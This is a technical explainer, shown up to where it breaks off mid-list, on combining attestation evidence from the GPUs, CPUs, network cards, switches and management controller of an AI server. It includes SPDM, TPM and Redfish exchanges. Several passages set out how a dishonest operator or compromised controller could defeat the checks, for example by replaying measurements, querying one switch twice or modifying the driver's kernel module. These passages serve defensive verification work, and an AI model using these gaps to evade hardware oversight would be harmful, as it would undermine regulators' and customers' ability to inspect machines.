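# Combining attestation evidence from the components of an AI server into one judgment

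## What does it mean to attest a whole AI server?

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report about its identity and state to a party elsewhere, which uses the report to decide how far to trust the device. A bank might use attestation to refuse transactions with any computer that cannot show it is in a good state. An AI server, the kind of machine that trains and runs large AI models, is harder to attest because it contains many devices. It has graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, ordinary processors (CPUs) that run the operating system, network cards that link it to other servers, switches that carry data between its parts, and a management controller that lets operators start, monitor and repair it remotely. Each of these is a small computer with its own firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Attesting the whole server means gathering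 reports from all these components and reaching one judgment about the machine.

### A server made of small computers

An AI server can contain many parts that run their own firmware. For the DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells as a complete system, the tables in the *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* have 21 entries, each with its own firmware version. They cover the GPUs, the management controller and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the CPUs), as well as a data switch from Broadcom, a network card from Intel, solid-state drives from Micron, the power supplies and several programmable logic chips.

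The firmware versions of a server's components can change independently. Compared with NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, the newer release has new firmware for the GPUs, the ConnectX-8 network cards and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to one another. It also includes security updates for the tray that holds them, but the BIOS stays at version 01.00.08. So someone who learns that a DGX B300 runs BIOS 01.00.08 still can't tell whether its GPUs have the security updates. NVIDIA estimates that updating the motherboard tray takes about an hour and fifty minutes if the operator updates its parts one after another. An interrupted update could leave a mix of old and new firmware.

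If a careful operator installs NVIDIA's combined package, one component's firmware version is probably a fair guide to the rest. But an attacker can rewrite a network card's firmware and leave the BIOS unchanged, so the BIOS version would not reveal the attack.

The CPU in a modern server can't reliably read every other part's firmware and report on it. On the old PCI and ISA buses, it could do roughly that because it had direct access to the cards' memory. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) explains why this no longer works on PCIe, the bus that connects most of the server's parts. PCIe behaves more like a network, with firmware at each end handling the messages, so a compromised card could answer a request for its firmware with a clean copy. The card therefore needs something inside it, below the firmware, that can report accurately on what the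 card is running.

### One device and one verifier

In the simplest case, one verifier, the party that judges the report, examines a report from one network card. The report consists mainly of measurements, which are recorded facts about the device's state. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, the output of a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, a common choice, always produces 48 bytes. Changing one bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes two such hashes for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. One covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that can be changed, and the other covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

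Firmware can't measure itself, because tampered firmware would report the hash of the good version. Measurement has to start lower down, in hardware and in code that nobody can rewrite. This is the root of trust, which *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." The trust is implicit because nothing beneath the root could measure it. Confidence in it comes from the manufacturer's assurance or from someone's security analysis of the chip.

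The device then signs its measurements with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate chain, a series of signed statements in which each key certifies the next, shows whose public key it is. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) describes such a chain for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware specifications. In the factory, the organisation that provisions the device certifies its permanent identity key. The identity key certifies an attestation key, which signs the measurements. The verifier follows the chain back to a root key that it already holds, called its trust anchor.

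Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) recommends that the chain also identify any updatable firmware the root of trust itself runs, using a signing key specific to that firmware. If an attacker steals a key through a flaw in the old firmware, the key still identifies that firmware, so verifiers can refuse it after the update.

All of this would still let an attacker record a good report on Monday, install bad firmware on Tuesday and replay Monday's report on Wednesday. To prevent replay the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device includes it in what it signs. The exchange then runs as follows:

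1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the device.
2. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, and returns them with its certificate chain.
3. The verifier follows the chain to its trust anchor and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate on the way.
4. It checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It compares each measurement with reference values, the values it knows to be acceptable or unacceptable.
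6. It signs a statement of what it found.

NVIDIA offers this as a service for its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes software on the server that collects the GPU's evidence, an online service that supplies signed reference values (called "golden" measurements), and another online service that compares the evidence with those values and returns a signed result. The fields listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* correspond closely to the steps above. For example, one field records whether the nonce matched, and another records whether the runtime measurements matched the reference values.

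A nonce shows that the device signed after the verifier sent that number, but not when the device took the measurements. The device may have hashed its firmware at boot, weeks earlier, and stored the result.

### Roles and messages

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published a general vocabulary for remote attestation in 2023. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles and the messages that pass between them, but does not prescribe a protocol or data format.

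| Role | Who might fill it for an AI server | Takes in | Sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server, or one part of it | Often a nonce | Evidence: signed measurements and other claims |
| Endorser | Usually a part's manufacturer | | Endorsements: signed statements that vouch for the part |
| Reference value provider | Usually a part's manufacturer | | Reference values |
| Verifier | A service of the chip maker, the cloud provider or a third party | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, an appraisal policy | Attestation result |
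| Relying party | A server that holds decryption keys; a job scheduler | Attestation result, a policy of its own | A decision to act or not |

Two further roles, the verifier's owner and the relying party's owner, belong to the people who write the policies. The verifier uses its owner's policy to turn evidence into findings, such as "genuine device, firmware two releases old." The relying party then uses its own owner's policy to decide how to act on those findings. A bank and a research laboratory could reasonably act differently on the same finding.

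Endorsements and reference values are easy to confuse, especially as the same manufacturer often issues both. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a follow-up that takes precedence over the RFC where the two differ, distinguishes them by what they describe. Endorsements and evidence both describe a device's actual state, but an endorsement comes from outside the device and covers things the device cannot assert about itself, such as how its hardware protects its keys. Reference values describe the states that would be acceptable or unacceptable in any device of that kind, and a single measurement may have several reference values where the evidence has only one value.

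One organisation can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA describes itself as both endorser and reference value provider for its network devices. It also runs a verifier for its GPUs. A relying party that uses that verifier with NVIDIA's reference values is trusting one company to build the GPU, specify its expected measurements and judge whether the evidence matches them.

### Layers within a device, parts within a machine

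RFC 9334 distinguishes two ways in which an attester can be complicated, and an AI server is complicated in both.

Layered attestation concerns the boot stages of one device. The RFC's example has a BIOS in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The BIOS measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel before starting it. The final evidence holds two sets of claims, one about the bootloader, signed by the BIOS, and one about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. If the verifier recognises the bootloader's hash as good, it has reason to believe what the bootloader reports about the kernel.

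A composite device is one whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of several parts that each produce evidence. The RFC's example is a large router used by telecom carriers. Its chassis has several slots, and each slot measures its own boot process and generates its own evidence. Only the main slot can communicate with the verifier, so it collects the other slots' evidence over links inside the router, adds evidence about the router's overall layout, and sends everything to the verifier. The router is the composite device (called a composite attester in later documents), the main slot is the lead attester, and each of the other slots is a component attester.

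The practical difference is that a good measurement of one component in a composite machine does not support trust in the others. No slot in the router measured another slot's firmware before that firmware started, so a sound main slot is no reason to believe that slot four is sound. Judging slot four requires its own evidence. A GPU in an AI server is layered internally, from its root of trust up to its running firmware, and is also one of many components in a composite machine.

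The router example makes attesting a server look slightly easier than it is, because a router has a main slot that reports on behalf of the others, and many servers have no such part. In Google's data centres, the management controller passes the verifier's requests to each root of trust and collects the signed answers, but Google gives it no authority over their content. Similarly, in Palmer and colleagues' design, a component may relay messages for another component attached to it but is not responsible for that component's trustworthiness.

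### How the result reaches the relying party

RFC 9334 describes two routes, each named after a familiar procedure.

In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed attestation result and presents that result to relying parties, much as a traveller shows one passport at many borders. Relying parties never handle the evidence, but they must decide how old a result they will accept, because the machine may have changed since the verifier issued it.

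In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer checks a candidate's history with former employers. The relying party can ask for a new check whenever it needs one. The drawback is that the evidence, including details of firmware versions and device identities, passes through the relying party.

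### Who wants to know

One main user is the cloud customer who wants to keep data confidential on someone else's machine. In the usual arrangement, which NVIDIA documents, when a program on the rented machine needs a key to decrypt a model, local software collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a remote verifier, which releases the key only if the evidence satisfies its policy. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a combined attestation result for protected virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intel calls its own version "composite attestation", partly because more than one verifier takes part. The RFC uses "composite" in a different sense.

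The other is an authority, such as a regulator or an inspector, that wants to know what a machine is and what it runs. RFC 9334 does not list an authority among its use cases. The closest is a network operator who wants trustworthy reports of the identity and version of the hardware and software on the network, for inventories and audits. Unlike the customer, who can withhold the key the machine needs, an authority that only asks questions has nothing to withhold unless the law gives it something. An authority may also care about parts that the customer can ignore. A customer's data might pass only through the CPU and GPU, but an inventory of the machine would also have to include the network cards and switches.

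Neither of these users has the machine on their own premises. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not the same devices elsewhere.

### What the verifier has to settle

No matter who asks, a server's verifier has to determine what each part reports, whether the parts form one machine, whether each part is acceptable, and what these findings imply about the whole server.

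Collecting the components' attestation reports mostly just takes work, though not a trivial amount. According to *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a server with N attesting devices currently requires N separate transactions, which return N separately signed reports in several formats.

Nothing in those answers shows that they came from the same server. A genuine GPU report could come from a GPU in a different one. Sun and colleagues propose that a lead attester sign for the whole set. They say its signature would prove that the set is fresh and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is complete or that the collector labelled each part correctly. Richardson and colleagues illustrate the problem of completeness with a car whose wheels each attest to their own condition. If the car has only three wheels, it is not trustworthy,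 even if all three are in good condition. To detect that a wheel is missing, the verifier needs to know from some other source how many to expect.

Judging whether a part is acceptable requires current reference values for that part from whoever supplies them. The DGX B300's tables have 21 entries, and several get new versions from one release to the next, which suggests how much work it takes to keep the reference values current.

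Finally, the response to a failed check depends on policy. Google's job scheduler compares a machine's measurements with a policy written for that individual machine, and a machine that fails gets no jobs or user data until it passes. Palmer and colleagues allow a platform to be less strict by admitting a doubtful component with reduced capacity, isolating it or repairing it. If every GPU in a server passed but one network card was running last month's firmware, Google's rule would keep the server out of service if its policy named the newer version. A cloud customer whose data never reaches that card unencrypted might release the key anyway.

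## What evidence does each component produce?

Each component that attests in an AI server returns a set of measurements, but the sets cover different things. The CPU can sign a report that covers one protected virtual machine and leaves out most of the server. A network card's report covers only the card. Some components return measurements without a signature, and some return nothing. So for each component, the verifier has to know who signs the measurements, what root of trust the signature depends on, and what the measurements leave out.

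### The CPU's report on a protected virtual machine

Server CPUs from Intel and AMD can run confidential virtual machines. The CPU encrypts the memory of these machines and keeps it out of reach of the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. Intel's technology is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both can produce an attestation report, which lets a customer who doesn't trust the cloud operator check what started inside the virtual machine.

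In TDX, a module of Intel-signed software running in a protected mode of the CPU gathers the measurements. The report's main fields are:

- MRTD, the measurement of the initial contents. While the hypervisor loads the first pages of the virtual machine's memory, the TDX module hashes them, and it fixes the result before the virtual machine runs. Those pages usually hold virtual firmware, the virtual machine's equivalent of a BIOS.
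- RTMR0 to RTMR3, four run-time measurement registers. Software in the virtual machine can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it: new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement), where ‖ means joining the two strings. Malware that starts late therefore can't erase what the firmware recorded before it. The virtual firmware and bootloader typically use these registers for the kernel and its settings.
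- Security version numbers for the TDX module, counters that Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw. The certificate behind the signature adds the version levels of the CPU's microcode and other low-level firmware.
- Attributes of the virtual machine, including whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the caller fills in, usually with a nonce or a hash that includes one.

The CPU authenticates this report with a secret key that works only on the same machine, so a remote verifier cannot check it. An Intel program called the quoting enclave, which also runs in protected memory, checks the report and signs it with a key that the verifier can trace to Intel's root certificate.

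On AMD's chips, a separate security processor hashes the initial contents and signs the report itself. It can derive its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its own firmware, so a chip with old firmware can't sign as if it had the new version. Google recommends this kind of firmware-specific key. SEV-SNP's report has no run-time registers, so a customer who wants to know which kernel started has to either include the kernel's hash in the initial contents or run a software security module inside the virtual machine to record later measurements.

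Neither report identifies the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management controller or the network cards. Intel and AMD deliberately left out the hypervisor because they designed these technologies so that the customer need not trust it. These omissions are a large gap for anyone who wants an inventory of the server, because the operator could replace every network card without changing any measurement in either report.

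### The TPM quote

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that records how a host booted. Its platform configuration registers (PCRs) work like TDX's run-time registers. A "quote" is a statement of the values in selected registers and the verifier's nonce, signed with the TPM's own attestation key. The firmware hashes each piece of code before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which doesn't measure anything itself. The quote can therefore be trusted only if the first code that the CPU runs can be trusted, because nothing earlier has measured that code.

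NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* lists what eight of these registers hold on one of its switch trays, which have an ordinary server CPU and a TPM:

| Register | What it records | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Core boot firmware and its built-in drivers | Yes |
| PCR1 | Host configuration | No |
| PCR2, PCR3 | Further firmware drivers and applications, and their settings | No |
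| PCR4 | Bootloaders | No |
| PCR5 | Boot manager settings and the disk's partition table | No |
| PCR6 | Manufacturer-specific data | No |
| PCR7 | Secure Boot policy, which says whose signatures the firmware accepts | Yes |

For six of the eight registers, therefore, a verifier has evidence but no reference value from NVIDIA to compare it with. PCR7 partly makes up for this. If it shows the expected Secure Boot policy, the bootloader must have carried an accepted signature. But an old bootloader with a known flaw could also carry an accepted signature, and only PCR4 would show the difference. An operator could create its own reference value for PCR4 by recording it on a machine it already trusts, but would have to do so again after each update.

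### Why the CPU can't measure the other devices

The TPM quote and the CPU's report both describe code that the CPU runs. On the classic PCI bus, the host could also hash each card's code, include the hashes in its own evidence and sign everything once, so the cards needed no keys. Richardson and colleagues call such a machine a Class 0 composite attester.

A host can't reliably verify a PCIe card's firmware by hashing it and signing the hash, because a compromised card can return a clean copy of its firmware. The host's signature would be genuine, but the hash would describe code that isn't running. Better software on the host wouldn't help, because the host can read the card's memory only through the card itself. Richardson and colleagues apply the same argument to InfiniBand, USB and Thunderbolt.

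A machine whose cards sign their own evidence is Class 1 in the taxonomy. In this class, the lead attester relays the evidence without evaluating it.

A signature from the card would achieve little if replaced firmware could use the signing key freely, so the root of trust has to sit beneath the firmware or beside it. Many chips have an internal root of trust. Others are paired with a small separate chip, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust (eRoT), that reads the flash memory holding the component's firmware. The eRoT therefore doesn't have to rely on what the component reports. But malware that exists only in the component's working memory would leave the flash and its hash unchanged, so this check would miss it.

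### An SPDM exchange, step by step

Most of the devices that sign for themselves use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) has since made it an international standard as well. The side that asks is the requester, often the management controller, and the device is the responder. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, in version 1.4.0, sets out the messages. A full exchange goes like this:

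1. The requester sends `GET_VERSION`, `GET_CAPABILITIES` and `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS`, in that order. It learns what the device supports, including whether it can sign measurements, and the two sides settle on hash and signature algorithms.
2. `GET_DIGESTS` fetches hashes of the device's certificate chains, which sit in numbered slots. If the requester already holds a chain with the right hash, it can skip the next step.
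3. `GET_CERTIFICATE` fetches the chain, in several pieces if it is long.
4. `CHALLENGE` carries a 32-byte nonce. The device signs a transcript of the exchange so far, so the requester can detect any message that someone altered on the way.
5. `GET_MEASUREMENTS` carries another nonce, the slot of the certificate chain to use, and a number. Zero asks how many measurements exist, 1 to 254 asks for one of them, and 255 asks for all.
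6. The device returns the measurements in order of their index, with a nonce of its own and a signature.
7. The requester, or a remote verifier that receives the messages, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

The `CHALLENGE` step is optional, but DMTF recommends completing it once before requesting measurements. `GET_MEASUREMENTS` clears the transcript that `CHALLENGE` would have signed, so skipping `CHALLENGE` leaves the certificate messages unauthenticated.

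A remote verifier needs more than the measurements to check the signature, because in SPDM 1.3 the signature covers the opening negotiation as well as the measurement requests and responses. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft based on SPDM 1.3, defines a format that carries all of this to a verifier outside the machine. The IETF's attestation working group had not yet adopted the draft when it issued its *Call for adoption* (IETF, 2026), which closed on 11 September.

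SPDM lets a device's maker decide whether the device can take new measurements on request and what most measurements mean. A device may return stored measurements under a fresh signature. If its capabilities show that it can't take new ones on request, DMTF tells a requester that needs them to reset the device first, which would interrupt a training run on a GPU. DMTF imposes no requirements on what indexes 1 to 239 contain, so index 2 can be a firmware hash on one device and a three-letter part name on another. A verifier needs the maker's table or a manifest from the device to interpret the measurements.

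Components don't even have to sign their measurements. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes the MA35D, an accelerator card from AMD, which owns Xilinx. The card can measure ten pieces of firmware, but it advertises support only for unsigned measurements. It also returns an error if the requester asks for all of them at once. A management controller connected directly to the card might be able to use these measurements, but a remote verifier would have to trust the controller to report them accurately.

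### GPUs

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs return their measurements over SPDM. A contributor to the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* describes the parts involved. An external root of trust starts first, controls the GPU board's flash memory and checks the firmware of a security processor on the GPU. Permanent code inside that processor checks the firmware again. The SPDM messages come from another processor on the GPU, the GSP, which has one isolated partition for handling SPDM and a separate one for signing.

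The measurements cover the VBIOS, which is stored in the GPU board's flash, and the firmware that the host's driver loads onto the GPU at startup. NVIDIA publishes separate reference manifests for the two, which appear in IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* as "VBIOS" and "driver" entries.

The word "driver" is misleading here. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user modified the driver's kernel module, loaded it and found that verification still passed. A reply explains that the GPU's microcontrollers run firmware that the driver loads onto them. The kernel module itself runs on the CPU, so any measurement of it would have to come from the CPU's side, either in the report on the virtual machine or in a TPM quote. A verifier that checks only the GPU's evidence would miss a modified kernel module. This supports Intel's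 (2026) position that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment.

In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the verifier learns each GPU's model, unique identifier, and driver and VBIOS versions, as well as whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. The result contains nothing about the programs each GPU is running or the AI model in its memory. A GPU training a forbidden model could return the same measurements as one rendering a film.

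The GPU's evidence also reaches the verifier through the driver, which has to run on the same server, so an operator who controls the host software can choose not to request it. The alternative is out-of-band attestation, in which the management controller collects the evidence without involving the host's operating system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, presented this in June as one way the company is extending its methods.

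### Network cards and data processing units

For its network cards NVIDIA publishes the full list of measurements. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* specifies SPDM 1.1 for collecting them, three minor versions behind DMTF's current text, with signed measurements. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* describe almost the same set for two generations of card. These are the more informative entries:

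| Index | What the card reports | Reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 11 | Hashes of the security controller's firmware and of the main network firmware | Yes |
| 3, 4 | Hashes of the server maker's configuration | Yes |
| 5, 6 | Hashes of NVIDIA's configuration | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Security version numbers | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | ConnectX-8 only |
| 13 | Hash of the configuration of this individual card | No |
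| 14 | Status of debug tokens | Yes, all bits zero |
| 15, 16 | Firmware hashes that should match those in the card's certificates | Yes |
| 18 | Lowest security version numbers | No |

Entry 14 covers debug tokens, which unlock functions that are disabled when a card is in normal use. The card keeps two bits for each of three kinds of token. One bit is set while the token is in use, and the other is set when the token is applied and stays set until the card is next reset. An attacker who applied a token, made a change and removed the token would therefore still fail the comparison, unless the card had since been reset.

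Entries 15 and 16 help detect firmware that misreports itself. In a scheme called DICE, which the older ConnectX-7 uses according to the IETF page, each boot stage hashes the next one before starting it and certifies a key for it, and the certificate can include the hash. A compromised later stage might send a false entry 16, but it couldn't rewrite a certificate that the previous stage had signed. The verifier detects the false entry by comparing it with the certificate.

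Entry 18, which has no reference value, shows the minimum firmware versions the card will accept, and therefore how far back an attacker could roll the firmware. A card could run the newest firmware and pass every comparison, yet still allow a later rollback to a flawed release. To guard against this, a verifier needs its own rule for entry 18.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card that has general-purpose processors and can run its own operating system. The table in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* begins much like those for the ConnectX cards, with a format version and a hash of the security controller's firmware. NVIDIA can publish reference values for firmware it wrote, but not for whatever software an operator installs on the DPU's processors. That software may handle all of the server's network traffic.

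### Management controller and switches: a worked inventory

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL is a rack-scale system with GPUs and CPUs in its compute trays and NVSwitch chips in its switch trays. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists everything in a switch tray that attests. There are five SPDM responders, all external roots of trust, and one TPM. The CPU in the table below is a small module that runs the switch's operating system, NVOS.

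| Part | Responder's name | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | `MGX_ERoT_BMC_0` | Its firmware image |
| FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits | `MGX_ERoT_FPGA_0` | The file that configures its circuits |
| CPU | `MGX_ERoT_CPU_0` | Boot firmware |
| First NVSwitch | `MGX_ERoT_NVSwitch_0` | Switch firmware |
| Second NVSwitch | `MGX_ERoT_NVSwitch_1` | Switch firmware |
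| CPU's TPM | None | NVOS bootloaders and some boot firmware settings |

The management controller acts as collector for the five responders. The verifier logs in to it over a dedicated network port and uses Redfish, DMTF's standard web interface for managing servers. With `{name}` replaced by a name from the table, the requests for each part are:

```
GET  /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity
GET  /redfish/v1/Chassis/{name}/Certificates/CertChain
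POST /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity/{name}/Actions/ComponentIntegrity.SPDMGetSignedMeasurements
GET  /redfish/v1/TaskService/Tasks/{task number}
GET  /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity/{name}/Actions/ComponentIntegrity.SPDMGetSignedMeasurements/data
```

The first request returns the list of responders, and the second returns a certificate chain. The third, a `POST`, starts a measurement. It carries the verifier's nonce, certificate slot 0 and the value 255, which selects all measurements. The management controller then runs the SPDM exchange inside the tray as a background task. The fourth request returns the task's progress, and the last fetches the signed result.

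None of these requests reaches the TPM. Its quotes come only through NVOS, over two other network ports connected to the CPU. An administrator logged in there runs one command to generate the quote and another to upload it:

```
nv action generate system security tpm <pcr list> <nonce> algorithm sha384
nv action upload system security tpm quotes.json
```

A verifier connected only to the management controller would therefore get five good answers and learn nothing about the bootloaders. A verifier that goes through NVOS can get all six, because NVOS can also fetch the SPDM measurements. On that route, however, the nonce for an SPDM request is optional, and the management controller generates one if the caller leaves it out. The answer then has a valid signature over a nonce that the verifier didn't choose, so it could be a replay of an old one.

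NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists the 64 measurements that each responder returns. Only 28 have reference values. Another 24 are unused, and the remaining 12 are mostly identifying details such as serial numbers, version strings and build dates. The useful ones describe the firmware of both the root of trust and the component, including the two copies of each kept in flash. They also include the fuses that block old firmware and cancelled signing keys, and the number of times a debug token has been installed. The spare firmware copy matters because it can become the active one, but it also causes false alarms. After an update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new firmware into the spare slot, and a verifier that requests measurements during that time will find a mismatch.

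Entry 2 gives the kind of component that the root of trust protects, so a compromised management controller can't pass off the FPGA's evidence as a switch's. But both switches report the same kind, and NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives one set of reference values for both, since they should run the same firmware. A compromised management controller could therefore query one switch twice and present the second response as the other switch's. The serial number would reveal this, but it has no reference value, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore such measurements during the comparison. Checking that the two certificate chains belong to different devices would be a sensible extra step.

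All these certificates chain back to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2025), the external roots of trust don't support attestation certificates from any other issuer, so an operator or regulator couldn't install its own signing authority in the tray.

Newer hardware changes some of this. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, along with the ConnectX cards and BlueField-3, among the devices that support SPDM over the server's internal management links. That chip is part of Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing now extends across the rack. Nertney and Gilson still list inconsistent implementations across the industry among the problems they have encountered, so better hardware from one company doesn't solve that problem for a server with parts from several.

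### Parts that produce no evidence

NVIDIA presents its list of attesting components in the GB200 switch tray as complete, so any other part of that tray produces no evidence of its own. This gap is easier to see in the DGX B300, whose firmware tables include parts such as power supplies and drives. The management controller can read a version number from a power supply, but that number is not a signed measurement. DMTF's definition of a device gives a fan as an example, so the standard doesn't exclude simple parts, but their makers would have to add a key and a root of trust for them to produce evidence.

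Older PCIe cards are a similar case. Poirier and colleagues allow a machine to list cards that can't attest, so operators can keep using them while they bring in newer ones. Each entry must contain the card's vendor and device numbers, read from its PCIe configuration registers. A lead attester may sign the list, but the signature only authenticates what the host read. A malicious card could present another card's numbers, for the same reason that it could return a clean copy of its firmware.

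Memory modules, cables and circuit boards typically cannot sign evidence. If someone spliced an extra device into a cable, no attestation report would show it unless a neighbouring component happened to measure something that the splice changed.

| Component | Evidence format | Signer | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU with TDX | TDX quote | Quoting enclave, with a key certified by Intel | Hypervisor, host operating system, other devices |
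| AMD CPU with SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP report | AMD's on-chip security processor | The same, and no run-time registers |
| Host boot process | TPM quote | TPM | Depends on the first boot code; on the GB200 switch tray, no reference value for bootloaders |
| NVIDIA GPU | SPDM measurements | Processor on the GPU | Driver code on the CPU, programs and models on the GPU |
| ConnectX network card | SPDM measurements | The card | No reference value for the minimum security versions |
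| BlueField-3 DPU | SPDM measurements | The card | No NVIDIA reference values for software the operator installs |
| Management controller (GB200 switch tray) | SPDM measurements | External root of trust | Malware only in working memory |
| NVSwitch (GB200 switch tray) | SPDM measurements | External root of trust | The same; two switches share one set of reference values |
| AMD MA35D accelerator | SPDM measurements | None | A remote verifier can't authenticate them |
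| Older PCIe card | Identification numbers | None, or the host for the whole list | Firmware and true identity |
| Power supplies, drives, logic chips | Often none | None, unless the maker has added a root of trust | Everything, where there is no evidence |
| Memory modules, cables, boards | None | None | Everything |

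## How is evidence from many parts tied to one machine and one moment?

Attesting a server's N devices takes N transactions, each of which returns a separately signed answer. Sun and colleagues at Microsoft and NVIDIA pointed out in September 2026 that no signed statement links these answers, so the verifier has to work out for itself which devices make up the machine. Suppose it receives good answers from a CPU, eight GPUs and two network cards. The signatures show that eleven genuine devices exist, but not that they share a chassis or that the chassis holds no other devices.

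The collector, the software or controller that fetches the devices' responses, makes this harder because the server's operator usually controls it, and the operator may be the party whose honesty is in question. A dishonest operator can't use the collector to forge a device's signature, but can use it to choose which devices to query, where to forward the queries and how to label each response. Any method of joining the responses therefore has to work without trusting the collector.

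### One nonce for every part

The simplest way to join the answers is to send every device the same nonce. If the verifier sends the nonce at time t₀ and receives all the answers by t₁, every device that signed the nonce did so between t₀ and t₁.

"One moment" is therefore an interval. A device could sign while running good firmware, then load something else before its neighbour signs. The verifier can reduce this risk by setting a short deadline, although the measurements may still date from the last boot.

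A shared nonce also doesn't show where the parts are, because the collector can pass the same nonce to a GPU in another building. In a February 2026 working copy of their taxonomy, Richardson and colleagues listed "nonce broadcast" as one way to bind a collection of evidence. In the March version, they removed it from the list and suggested that the lead attester's signature could cover the broadcast nonce.

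If several verifiers take part, each would normally generate its own nonce. Richardson and colleagues give two ways to handle this. The verifier that starts the process can generate and sign one nonce for the others to use with the components they judge. Or each verifier can keep its own nonce, but then any result a verifier passes on needs a separate check that it is recent.

### A signature over the whole set

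In Sun and colleagues' proposal, the lead attester, such as the server's platform root of trust, signs for the whole set by issuing an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the IETF's standard format for signed claims about a device. They call the result a composite EAT. The proposal is at an early stage, and the IETF lists Sun and colleagues' first version as an individual draft. It works like this:

1. The verifier generates a new 32-byte nonce for the request.
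2. The collector uses that nonce to get evidence from each component that can sign one.
3. The collector files each component's evidence under a name, such as `env.gpu.0` or `env.nic.0`, without changing any of it.
4. The collector gives the lead attester the list of names, with a SHA-384 digest of the evidence filed under each.
5. The lead attester signs a token that contains the nonce, its own identifier, its own measurements, and the list of names and digests.
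6. The collector sends the verifier this token and the full evidence together, in one bundle.

The operator chooses the names. Each name describes a place in the machine that a part should fill, so a replacement network card can take the name of the card it replaces.

The collector has to leave each device's evidence unchanged because the device signed an exact string of bytes. If the collector translated everything into one common format, the signatures would no longer verify. The bundle can instead hold each piece of evidence in its original format, such as SPDM measurements from one component and another component's own EAT.

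The lead attester signs digests of the evidence, rather than the evidence itself, to limit its work. Each digest is 48 bytes long, even when the evidence runs to many kilobytes of measurements and certificates, which helps when the lead attester is a small security chip. The chip also needs no firmware for answering SPDM requests about itself, because its own measurements go directly into the token.

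The names in the signed token must exactly match the names in the accompanying evidence. A verifier must reject a bundle if a component listed in the token has no evidence, or if any evidence belongs to a component the token doesn't list.

The lead attester doesn't check the components' evidence before signing it. Richardson and colleagues call an attester that signs another's evidence without verifying it a "signing fool". In Sun and colleagues' design, the verifier makes up for this by checking both the lead attester's signature and each component's own. If it checked only the lead attester's signature, it would accept any bytes the collector had written.

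### An example with two devices

Sun and colleagues include a complete bundle for a machine with one accelerator and one network card. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
Signed by the lead attester
  nonce          00 01 02 ... 1f
  identifier     01 11 11 ... 11
  measurements   one 48-byte value for the lead attester
  components     env.accel.0   SHA-384 a24620...388c
                 env.nic.0     SHA-384 3032f9...0cf1

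Carried alongside
  env.accel.0    the accelerator's own signed token
  env.nic.0      SPDM measurements and a certificate chain
```

The bundle is 1,682 bytes long. The signed token, which includes the lead attester's certificate, takes up 946 bytes, and the accelerator's evidence takes up 677. The network card's evidence is a 24-byte placeholder, which is shorter than its digest.

The verifier makes six checks:

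1. The bundle has the required format and uses the required algorithms.
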